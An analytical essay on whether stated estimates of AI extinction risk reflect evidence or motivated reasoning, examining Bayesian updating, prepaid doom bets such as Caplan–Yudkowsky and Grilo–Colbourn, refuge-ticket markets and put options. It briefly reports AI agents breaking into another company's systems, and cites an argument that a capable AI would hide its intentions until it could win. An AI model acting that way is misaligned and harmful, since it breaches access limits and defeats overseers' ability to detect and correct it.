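# Tests for motivated reasoning in beliefs about AI risk: bets, updating and persuasion

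## What a test for motivated reasoning must distinguish

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty, and people who work on AI hold views near both extremes. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) includes several examples. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, gives no figure but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

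These people mean different things by p(doom). Scribner notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The deadline matters too. Tim Harford, an economist writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, cites a project that has AI systems forecast the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people. The forecasts are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, so the upper bound is ten times higher for the later date. A p(doom) is hard to compare with others unless it specifies an outcome and a date.

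Disagreement on this scale makes each side suspect the other's motives. People with high estimates of AI risk (the concerned) suspect those with low estimates (the sceptical) of avoiding a frightening possibility. The sceptical suspect the concerned of enjoying the drama or profiting from it. Three kinds of test might show whether either suspicion is right: offering people bets on their estimates, checking whether they respond equally to good and bad news, and putting them in tournaments where they argue with forecasters who disagree. Designing these tests requires a clear account of what they must distinguish, and "honest" versus "motivated" is too coarse.

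### The charges on each side

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems act on human values, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, an estimate that, unlike most p(doom) figures, specifies both an outcome and a deadline.

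The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), though he also defended Coxon against attacks on his character. Ball described the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Forlini reported that LeCun thought Amodei was "deluded" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

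Sceptics of AI risk face the same accusation. Futrelle (2026) makes it in the title of *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) granted that the dangers of AI are real but argued that "doomerism may be counterproductive". The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* with a list of Pinker's remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023, each of which he reads as a failed prediction that AI systems would stop getting more intelligent. He concluded, "I feel like you're just being stubborn." In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports Alexander's own estimate of the risk as between one in five and one in three, with no date.

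Critics accuse people who worry about AI risk of being deluded or of taking part in a corporate scare campaign. These charges are in some tension, because deluded people believe what they say, while a company running a scare campaign need not. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) sorts the scare-campaign theories by the motive they attribute to the companies: making the product sound powerful, distracting from present harms, or, in the most popular version, seeking regulation that only a few big firms could survive. Evidence against all of these theories would not refute the charge of delusion.

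### What motivated reasoning is

The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". This can be a wish only to be right, which tends to make people think harder. The trouble comes from what she calls directional goals, where the person wants to reach a particular conclusion.

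A motivated reasoner searches her memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion she wants and builds a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, rather than simply deciding to believe it. She does not notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, calls this an "illusion of objectivity". One of Kunda's examples is a student who hopes to do well, recalls past successes more readily than failures, and works out a theory of why someone with that student's personality should succeed.

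People believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Reason presumably constrains beliefs about AI extinction less than beliefs about most subjects, since nobody has seen the event and a clever person can find respectable arguments for a very wide range of probabilities.

Motivated reasoning is processing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants to believe, which can be alarming as easily as comforting. People can want to believe something without wanting it to happen. A researcher who has worked for ten years to prevent a catastrophe does not want it to happen, but might find it painful to conclude that it was never likely. Training does not guarantee protection against this bias. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan points to research in which expert scientists skewed even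 their deliberate analysis towards results they hoped for. He adds that seeing the bias only in one's opponents may itself be motivated reasoning.

### Four sources of a stated estimate

Suppose someone says that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2036. They might have based that number on evidence, by weighing the arguments and the behaviour of actual systems. It could still be wrong, because evidence can mislead.

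It might instead be a sincere but motivated belief. A belief is sincere if the person holds it and would act on it in private, whatever produced it. LeCun is alleging sincere but motivated belief when he says "deluded", and Alexander probably is too when he says "stubborn".

The person may also not hold the belief they state. Expressive responding is stating a belief one does not hold in order to show loyalty or attitude, as a football supporter might predict a win he does not expect. Harford observes that sincerely trying to predict the future is only one use of forecasts, and that people also make them as small talk, to grab attention or to build a reputation. A company that talked up extinction to sell software would be doing something similar for money. People can also understate their beliefs. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Coxon as saying that many executives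 and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, their public estimates of the risk are lower than their real ones. This is one man's testimony about unnamed colleagues, so it deserves limited weight.

Rewards for accuracy should affect these cases differently. They give an expressive responder a reason to report what he privately thinks, but may do little for somebody whose reasoning went wrong years ago. Kunda describes experiments in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock told people they would have to justify their judgements. The warning reduced bias if it came before they saw the information, and had no effect if it came afterwards. Most people with a firm p(doom) saw much of the information about AI risk long ago.

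The remaining possibility is that the number has no firm basis. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They look for anything that could justify a particular figure to someone who doubts it. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has been compared to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but they argue that nobody can learn from these whether humans will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can calculate the danger from asteroids because the system is purely physical and they have a theory of it, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, and when it is given as a percentage, readers used to insurers' figures will trust it more than they should.

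Some people who give these estimates partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND goes further in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), calling the forecasts "prophecies" because they all rest on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

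The criticism that no method can justify an estimate of 20% applies equally to an estimate of 0.1% and to having "zero concerns". A guess can still be informative, since a person who answers 20% is probably more worried than one who answers 1%. But if a number has no firm basis, it should change by more than any news could explain when the person is asked again a month later or the question is reworded.

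Real estimates presumably combine several influences. Someone can start from the evidence, skew it a little toward the conclusion they prefer, and round the result to a figure that sounds right to the people around them.

### The motive term

Bayes' rule fixes how a probability ought to change when evidence arrives, and it takes its simplest form in log-odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

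posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio

Here "prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it. The economist Michael Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds one term for motivated reasoning:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio + (strength of motive × attractiveness of the conclusion)

Thaler wrote his version for people judging whether a news source is truthful, but the same form applies to any claim. Attractiveness is how much a person likes believing the claim minus how much he likes believing its denial, so it can be negative. Strength, which Thaler calls susceptibility, is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule and positive for a motivated reasoner. A motivated reasoner therefore behaves as if he had received one extra piece of evidence that always favours the conclusion he prefers.

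The difficulty is that an outsider hears only the total. Here are six imaginary people, three of whom say 10% and three 0.1%, in natural logarithms:

| Person | Prior log-odds | Evidence | Motive | Total | Stated p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence raised the estimate | −4.60 | +2.40 | 0 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Worried from the start | −2.89 | +0.69 | 0 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Drawn to alarm | −4.60 | 0 | +2.40 | −2.20 | 10% |
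| Evidence lowered the estimate | −2.20 | −4.71 | 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| Unworried from the start | −6.91 | 0 | 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| Drawn to reassurance | −2.20 | 0 | −4.71 | −6.91 | 0.1% |

The person drawn to alarm has the same prior as the person whom the evidence worried, but has multiplied the odds by eleven only out of preference. An observer can't tell this from the 10% estimate alone. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when critics showed that they could reinterpret every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning as the ordinary effect of prior beliefs, as Kunda recounts. Thaler makes the same point about disagreement in general. If we observe two people's beliefs only once, we can't tell whether they differ because they started with different priors, because they get their news from different sources, or because one of them distorts what he reads.

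Honest people can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Futrelle took that summer's reports as grounds for fear and aggressive regulation. The L.A. Times column that quotes Vermeer blamed human handlers who had encouraged the behaviour and stopped watching. Someone who thinks careless supervision would produce such episodes whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe should assign a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely change their estimate of the risk. That reading alone does not show whether their reasoning is motivated or sound.

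Motivated reasoning can also bias a person's prior. That prior is the result of earlier updating, so a motive that distorted someone's updating for years can still affect their beliefs even if the current motive term is zero. An experiment that measures only how people respond to new information would miss this bias.

Thaler's equation describes belief and leaves out two things that can make a stated estimate differ from it. Expressive responding can shift the estimate up or down, and noise can too, especially when the number has no firm basis. Each estimate therefore depends on at least five unknowns, and an experimenter has to hold some of them fixed, or know them in advance, to learn anything about the rest. Thaler does this by sending people messages from which a Bayesian would infer nothing, so any change in their estimates must come from something other than Bayesian updating.

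### When a result counts as evidence

The likelihood ratio is also the standard for judging a test. A result is informative only if it is more probable under one of the four sources than under the others. If people would behave the same way whether their estimates came from evidence or motive, observing that behavior does not help distinguish the two.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said during the September quarrel that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This pattern gives little support to the concerned, because it is about equally probable under three explanations. Senior employees may be more concerned because they know more of the evidence, because they have put more of their lives into the idea that their work is momentous and so have a motive to believe it, or because a company that talks about extinction promotes people who talk about it too.

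Alexander's reply to the corporate-plot theories is better. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If the warnings were a commercial tactic, people with nothing to sell should be much less worried, so the survey is evidence against a commercial motive. He adds that the leaders who now give these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies, which also counts against the theory. But the survey is weak evidence about other motives, since academics may also like to think their field is very important. Nor can it rule out that the estimates have no firm basis, since 10% is the kind of round figure people choose when they have no method.

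Motives can push one person's estimate of AI risk both up and down. An employee of an AI company may enjoy thinking that his work is the most important in history, but he may also own shares, be fond of his colleagues and want a clear conscience. A sceptical academic may want to look level-headed, or to defend a published prediction that the technology would stall. Anyone can list such motives, so a list proves little. A test has to measure the size and direction of their net effect.

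Showing that a motive biased a belief does not show that the belief is false. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and a good experiment finds that preference tripled the odds behind that estimate. Removing the bias takes the odds from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. Suppose a sceptic says 1%, and the experiment finds that preference cut his odds to a third. His corrected estimate is about 2.9%. Both people were biased by the same factor, in opposite directions, and both corrected estimates are still a substantial chance of catastrophe.

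## Bets on human extinction that pay the pessimist first

Offering people a bet is an old way to test whether they mean what they say, but someone who fears extinction can't gain from an ordinary bet on it, however sure they are. Suppose Alice bets Bob $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030. She has to pay him if she is wrong, but nobody will be left to pay her if she is right. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that extreme technological change, good or bad, may also do away with the currency.

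In a prepaid bet, Bob gives money now to Alice, who expects human extinction, and she repays it with a premium if humanity still exists on a set date. If she is right, she gets to use the money and never has to repay it. The economist Garett Jones described this bet on the economics blog Econlib (2012). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, had already suggested a version in gold. The person who expected a later catastrophe would pay an ounce a year until the earlier predicted date, and would then receive two ounces a year.

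### The three bets

Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet in January 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the worry about extinction from AI "fanciful". Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. Because he could hardly collect after the world ended, Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on its end from any cause.

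*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the largest of the bets, made in 2024. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had moved his giving from AI safety to animal welfare, wanted to raise money for animals by betting with someone very worried about AI. He chose Greg Colbourn, who thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom if it came. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must send €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo picks.

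Colbourn then made a bet with Caplan as well. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250 up front. Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if he loses. The terms and deadline are the same as in the 2017 bet.

| | Caplan–Yudkowsky | Grilo–Colbourn | Caplan–Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Paid at once | $100 | €10,000 | $250 |
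| Repaid if humanity survives | $200 | €20,000 | $500 |
| Deadline | 1 January 2030 | End of 2027 | 1 January 2030 |
| Equivalent real interest rate | 5.5% a year | 21% a year | About 21% a year |

The last row treats each bet as a loan. The pessimist repays double the sum in every case, but Yudkowsky has 13 years to do so and Colbourn has less than four. Caplan says his second bet is a much better deal for him. He adds that AI doomers should think the reverse, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

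All three contracts cover only extinction, so someone whose p(doom) also includes the collapse of civilisation or permanent loss of control could be right about the catastrophe and still owe the money.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the concerned person receives a sum X, spends it at once, and owes 2X after T years if humanity survives. Let p be her probability of extinction by then. Let d be the real rate at which she discounts the future for reasons other than extinction, so that a dollar today is worth as much to her as 1 + d dollars next year. She should accept if the money now is worth more than the repayment she expects to make:

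X > (1 − p) × 2X / (1 + d)^T

Dividing by X and rearranging gives the break-even probability:

p > 1 − (1 + d)^T / 2

Without discounting, she needs p above 50%, because she promises to repay double. Discounting lowers this threshold, and over 13 years it lowers it a lot. T is 13 years for the 2017 bet and about 3.7 years for each of the others.

| Real discount rate | Break-even p, 2017 bet | Break-even p, 2024 and 2026 bets |
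|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 6% | None | 38% |
| 10% | None | 29% |
| 20% | None | 2% |

"None" means that the bet is attractive even to someone certain that humanity will survive. Someone who discounts the future at 6% a year should have accepted Caplan's $100 in 2017 even with no fear of AI, and someone paying 30% interest on a credit card should want the 2026 terms. People may therefore accept because they are impatient or short of cash, so an observer who doesn't know their discount rate, d, cannot infer p, the probability they assign to extinction.

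The same formula applies to the sceptic if the return on his other investments replaces d, and he should accept if his p is below the threshold. Caplan saw his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money by investing it elsewhere. Grilo assumed a real return of 5% on his shares, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by the time of repayment. He therefore needed to expect at least 60% of the €20,000 to be repaid, and he expected about 90%.

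By that calculation, the bet is only weak evidence of what Grilo believes. He puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, but the bet would be profitable for anyone who put the probability of extinction by the end of 2027 below about a third, assuming a 5% return and a 90% chance that Colbourn pays if both are alive.

The economist Robin Hanson had made the underlying objection to Yudkowsky's gold contract, which was that such bets would just reveal interest rates. Those rates reflect both people's preference for having things sooner and their beliefs about whether anyone will have to pay. Yudkowsky eventually agreed, calling the objection "a bit knockdown" in the 2012 discussion thread *Betting on bad futures* and saying he should simply have replied "Oops".

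Moderate estimates of the risk barely affect the highest interest rate a person should accept on a loan. Someone who discounts at 5% and gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction within ten years should be willing to borrow for that period at up to 6.1%. Someone with the same discount rate who puts the chance at 0.1% should stop at 5.01%. The gap is about one percentage point, and borrowers differ by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.

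### Keeping the money, or borrowing it elsewhere

The formula assumes that the concerned person spends the money before the deadline. If she invests it instead, the bet stops measuring her fear. Suppose she earns a real return i. In the futures where humanity dies out, her investments are worthless and so is her debt. In the others she gains X(1 + i)^T and pays 2X. Her expected profit is:

(1 − p) × [X(1 + i)^T − 2X]

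Changing p changes the size of this profit but never its sign. The bet makes money if i is high enough to double the stake and loses money otherwise. Zach Stein-Perlman made the point in the comments on Grilo's post that betting on doom can't be good for you unless you spend everything before the debt falls due or are really betting on high returns to capital. Colbourn admitted to "some element" of betting on high returns. He expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double if humanity survived. Someone with those expectations and no fear of AI would also want Grilo's €10,000.

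Spending the money does not rescue the test if a bank will lend on better terms. A bank, too, goes unpaid if everyone dies. Under Caplan's 2017 announcement the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. *Loans are bets on doom* spells out the equivalence: $100 now against $200 in ten years is a loan at 7.18% a year, with all the interest deferred to the end. If a bank charges a real rate b, the advantage of the bank loan over the bet, in present value, is:

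(1 − p) × X × [2 − (1 + b)^T] / (1 + d)^T

This is positive whenever the bank's debt less than doubles by the deadline. The sign again doesn't depend on p, so the concerned person should prefer the cheaper loan whether her p is 1% or 90%, unless she is certain of extinction. Stein-Perlman thought Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later.

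Colbourn answered that he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Even at 15% a year, he would owe about €16,700 by the end of the bet, which is less than he promised Grilo. But such loans also tie up assets and expose the borrower to the lender's failure. Grilo's better reply was that a person who gains from borrowing should take the cheapest loans first, then take the bet as well once further loans would be as expensive. If so, we can interpret her refusal of the bet only if we know how much she has already borrowed.

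A writer who does fear AI was unenthusiastic for much the same reason. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, he put a 50% chance on passing a point of no return by 2030, after which money would be worth nothing to him. He had already taken a prepaid bet, and judged it "strictly inferior" to a low-interest loan. He also had little use for extra money, because he needed knowledge and help instead. He preferred to wager effort. Capable people who expected AI later would act on his forecast for five years, and he would act on theirs afterwards.

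### Default and collateral

The sceptic may not be repaid, because someone who expects the world to end has reason to spend the money rather than save it. One participant in *Betting on bad futures* concluded that Bob, the sceptic, would therefore never lend to Alice, the pessimist. Another replied that Alice could still work off the debt, though bankruptcy might release her. The more sincerely Alice believes in doom, the less likely she may be to repay, so a sceptic who refuses the bet may fear only that she will default.

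A commenter on Grilo's post argued that if you think the world is almost certainly doomed and that money might save it, it would seem crazy to hold any back for a creditor. Colbourn said that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", and that he would reject this attitude even at 90%, because using up shared goods for short-term gain had created the danger. Grilo relied partly on Colbourn's altruism and partly on financial information Colbourn gave him.

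Collateral would protect the sceptic, but it takes away the concerned person's gain. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Colbourn, and commenters on Grilo's post also discussed it. To guarantee a repayment of €20,000, Colbourn would have to lock away at least that much. If he has €20,000, he can give €10,000 to PauseAI himself and keep the rest. If the world ends, he has had an extra €10,000 to use beforehand. If it survives, he still has €10,000, whereas under the bet Grilo would take the whole €20,000. He does better without the bet in both cases, unless the locked assets more than double in value. Colbourn replied that he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting beyond five years and meant to hold half his wealth for the long term anyway, which explains why he was willing to lock assets away but not what he gained by it.

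A house is a partial exception, since its owner can pledge it and still live in it, as a participant in the *Betting on bad futures* thread pointed out. Colbourn was willing to pledge one, but he had heard from someone who consulted a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract. Drafting it as a mortgage might make it subject to usury limits and other rules on home lending. Escrow needs a third party whom both sides trust, and an automatic cryptocurrency contract needs collateral worth far more than the debt, in case the market crashes. Colbourn preferred to stake his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved, though he accepted that strangers might not take his word for it. He and Grilo settled on donations partly because donations make trust easier.

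### Small stakes and publicity

A bet discourages insincerity only if the bettor would mind losing. Silas Barta, commenting on Caplan's 2017 post, mocked the idea of proving sincerity about the weightiest matters by betting trivial sums. At a real discount rate of 5%, someone who privately gave extinction no chance would lose about $6 in present value by accepting the 2017 bet, about $170 by accepting the 2026 bet, and about €6,700 by accepting Grilo's.

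€6,700 might be a fair price for a campaigner to pay for advertising. Colbourn said his major motivation was "signalling". He thought a small bet would have less impact because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one, and he offered to go as high as $250,000. He said it would be a win if the attention persuaded even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did. One critic objected to people presenting money-losing bets as statements of belief when they hope to recover the loss through publicity. Colbourn denied that he expected a loss, since he saw a 50% chance of never having to repay.

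Colbourn also said that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more to him than twice as much in 2028. This implies a discount rate above 20%, and at that rate the bet is worth taking whatever the probability of extinction. His hurry presumably comes from fear of AI, so the bet is still some evidence of that fear. But someone who put the risk at 5% and thought that only early campaigning could work would have made the same choice.

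Yudkowsky explained his unusual motive in a comment under Caplan's announcement. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival in order to exploit Caplan's ability to win. The agreement required Caplan to mention this motive when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky added that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", so it isn't proof that he gave extinction by 2030 any particular probability.

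Another commenter there described a bet he made with Yudkowsky in 2008. He paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Ignoring discounting, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought this outcome less than 1% likely. He might have thought so because he expected such an AI to kill everyone, or because he doubted that anyone would build it while the debt still mattered. A $10 bet is too small to show much about either belief. Still, tying repayment to the arrival of the technology, rather than to a date, brings the bet closer to what the two sides disagree about.

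### Bets on policy and tickets to a shelter

Simon Lermen, who thinks prepaid bets give both sides incoherent incentives, has proposed a bet that pays the concerned person in a future where she expects to be alive. She bets that governments will adopt a protective policy, such as a moratorium on data centres in the United States before 2030. She expects to live longer if the policy is adopted, so a dollar won is worth more to her than a dollar lost. She should therefore accept odds that other people would turn down.

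Suppose, for example, that Alice gives a moratorium a 10% chance of passing. She expects a 90% chance of living to spend her money if it passes and a 50% chance if it fails, and she would save any money she didn't bet. Someone who considered only the moratorium's chance of passing would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it passes. Alice also considers whether she will be alive to spend the money, so she multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by the ratio of her two chances of survival, 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. This gives odds of 1 to 5, so she should pay up to about 17 cents.

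The proposal gives a frightened person a sensible way to bet, but it measures her fear poorly. An observer who sees Alice pay 15 cents can't tell whether she fears AI or just thinks Congress is more likely to pass the moratorium than the market price implies. The price she will pay also depends on how much she thinks the moratorium would help. Somebody who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving with or without it has a ratio of 1 and should pay no more than 10 cents, even though he is more frightened than she is. Lermen's critics added that money may be worth less after a complete policy success. If Alice wants the money for reducing the risk, it does the most good when the outcome is close. If AI that serves everyone makes most goods plentiful, she may hardly need it. Her stake also gives whoever takes the other side a reason to oppose the moratorium.

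Hanson's own solution, in *Refuge Markets*, is to trade something that stays valuable until just before a disaster. He imagines a refuge, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. A ticket would entitle its holder to a place there during a particular period, and people could trade tickets years ahead. A trader who foresaw trouble could buy early and sell at a profit when others became alarmed, without waiting for the disaster.

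Ticket prices would also move with interest rates and general wealth, which was the problem with the prepaid bet. Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection. In a later version, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, he measures danger by how many resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket. Interest rates affect both prices alike, so their effects roughly cancel. He also suggests tickets that are valid only if a certain event happens first, such as the start of a geo-engineering programme. Comparing these with tickets valid only if the programme doesn't start would show whether traders expect it to make disaster more likely. He cites a cost of $2 million for a shelter that supports 36 people for four years, and accepts that someone would have to subsidise the market.

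A reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets just when they became valuable. Hanson replied that useful prices require only a substantial chance that the refuge will honour them. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises an objection that is harder to answer. People who overestimate the risk gradually lose money on tickets they never need, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes. Traders would therefore lose money through excessive alarm far more reliably than through complacency, which is a serious fault in a test meant to treat both alike.

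Extinction by AI poses a further difficulty because a refuge ticket is worth a premium only against disasters that the refuge would help its occupants survive. Many people concerned about AI imagine one able to reach everyone, including those in the refuge. Someone certain of this would pay nothing extra for the ticket, and neither would someone who thought AI harmless.

### What refusal shows

Caplan reports that after his bet with Yudkowsky, nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Colbourn did, even though Yudkowsky has many followers. He also says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively. Asking about borrowing covers a person's finances beyond such bets. One possible interpretation is that people who say they are worried about AI don't believe what they say.

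The break-even table gives a simpler explanation. At a discount rate of 5%, the 2026 terms are worth taking only for someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at about 40% or more. Evan Hubinger's estimate was above 10% within a decade. Someone who says 10% should refuse Caplan's offer if sincere and would also refuse if exaggerating, so the refusal is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is near 1). A nearer deadline removes most of the discounting, but sincere people with low estimates should still refuse. The person who started the *Betting on bad futures* thread in September 2012 had colleagues who worried that the world would end that year, and they rejected the bets he proposed. If they would have had to repay double, refusing was reasonable for anyone who thought the end less than about 50% likely, and people can worry about much smaller chances than that.

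Refusing the bet is stronger evidence when the person claims that extinction by 2030 is 80% likely, can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere and has a good use for the money. Even then, they might decline because they hate debt or find the bet ghoulish.

Sceptics refuse these bets too. Colbourn advertised similar terms on social media for about a year before his agreement with Grilo. By his account, he found one taker, for about $30, and tried without success to interest Caplan. The lack of takers doesn't show that sceptics secretly expected to die. Many had probably never seen the offer, as Grilo hadn't until about two months before he made his bet, and lending money to a stranger who expects the world to end is risky at any interest rate. After Grilo's post, several people volunteered to bet against Colbourn, one for six figures, while another insisted on security such as a building.

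A sceptic's refusal to bet would be more informative if repayment were well secured. If he were certain to be repaid in every future where humanity survived, the 2026 terms would give him a real return of about 21% a year, and it would be strange for someone with "zero concerns" to turn that down. But the concerned person would then have to set aside the repayment in advance, and she would usually do better to spend her own money instead of betting.

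## Investments, savings and debt as evidence of belief

In a prepaid bet, a sceptic lends money to someone who expects the world to end and has to trust them to repay it. Investors don't need that trust, because they can trade on many predictions with strangers through an exchange. People also have to decide how much to save and borrow, so their finances might show what they believe even if they never bet.

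A holding is "long" if it gains when a price rises and "short" if it gains when the price falls. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued since at least 2024 that people who fear an AI catastrophe should in some way be short the stock market. He repeated the argument in August 2026 in *Mistakes in financial economics*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that short positions "reveal your true soul", while long positions are "easy bets" because they earn a normal return even for someone who is totally wrong about AI.

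### Cowen's put options

Cowen was replying to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a smaller chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers concluded that shorting the market would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen suggested staying long with most of one's money and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options.

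A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share, or a whole share index, at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose an index stands at 100 and a put allows its owner to sell at 70. The put is "out of the money" because the index is worth more than 70, and it might cost only 1. If the index falls to 50, the owner can buy at 50 and sell at 70, which returns 20 times what she paid. If the index stays above 70, she loses only the 1. She can also resell the put early, at a higher price if other investors have become more worried about a fall.

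Puts therefore answer part of Chivers's objection, because they don't require anyone to bet against the boom he expects. They pay only if prices crash while the owner can still collect and spend the money. Cowen's test depends on his view that most of the bad scenarios include such a moment, with "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe" well before everyone dies.

Three imaginary people are each considering spending $5,000 a year on put options that would pay $100,000 in a crash. All three see a 3% chance each year of a crash unrelated to AI. Clara and Daniel both put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at 20%. Clara expects a gradual catastrophe, in which a public crisis crashes the markets first. She thinks half of such crises would end in extinction, so she must give a crisis a 40% chance within the ten years, or about 5% a year. Daniel expects AI to kill everyone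 without warning. Erin thinks extinction is very unlikely, but sees a 40% chance that AI companies disappoint their investors and bring the market down.

| | p(doom) within ten years | Yearly chance of an AI-related crash | Yearly chance of any crash | Expected payoff from $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 20% | 5% | 8% | $8,000 |
| Daniel | 20% | 0% | 3% | $3,000 |
| Erin | 0.1% | 5% | 8% | $8,000 |

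The puts pay 20 times the premium, so they are worth buying for anyone who thinks the yearly chance of a crash is above 1 in 20. Clara and Erin should buy them and Daniel shouldn't, although Daniel fears extinction as much as Clara does. An observer who sorted the three by whether they bought puts would group Erin, who is sceptical of the risk, with Clara, who is concerned about it.

The table also makes Clara's case look slightly stronger than it is. If she gets no use from money she collects shortly before extinction, half of her AI-related payoffs are worthless to her and the expected value falls to $5,500. A crisis also might not cause a crash, because an AI system that alarms the public may convince investors that its makers will earn a fortune.

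### Sudden catastrophe as a defence

Cowen says he often hears Daniel's answer. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he quotes someone who expects AIs to control all infrastructure before any humans start to worry. Cowen replies that this person is already worried. If he can see the danger coming, Cowen argues, other people should see it too as cyberattacks and similar incidents multiply, and then markets will move. Cowen asks, "If the pending data will not persuade anyone else of your view ..."

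This works well against someone who treats each new incident as a warning, since he believes public evidence exists and is growing. It works less well against someone whose fear rests on a theoretical argument that a capable AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He can coherently expect the evidence to look reassuring until the end. Cowen calls such a view absurd but accepts that it isn't strictly self-contradictory.

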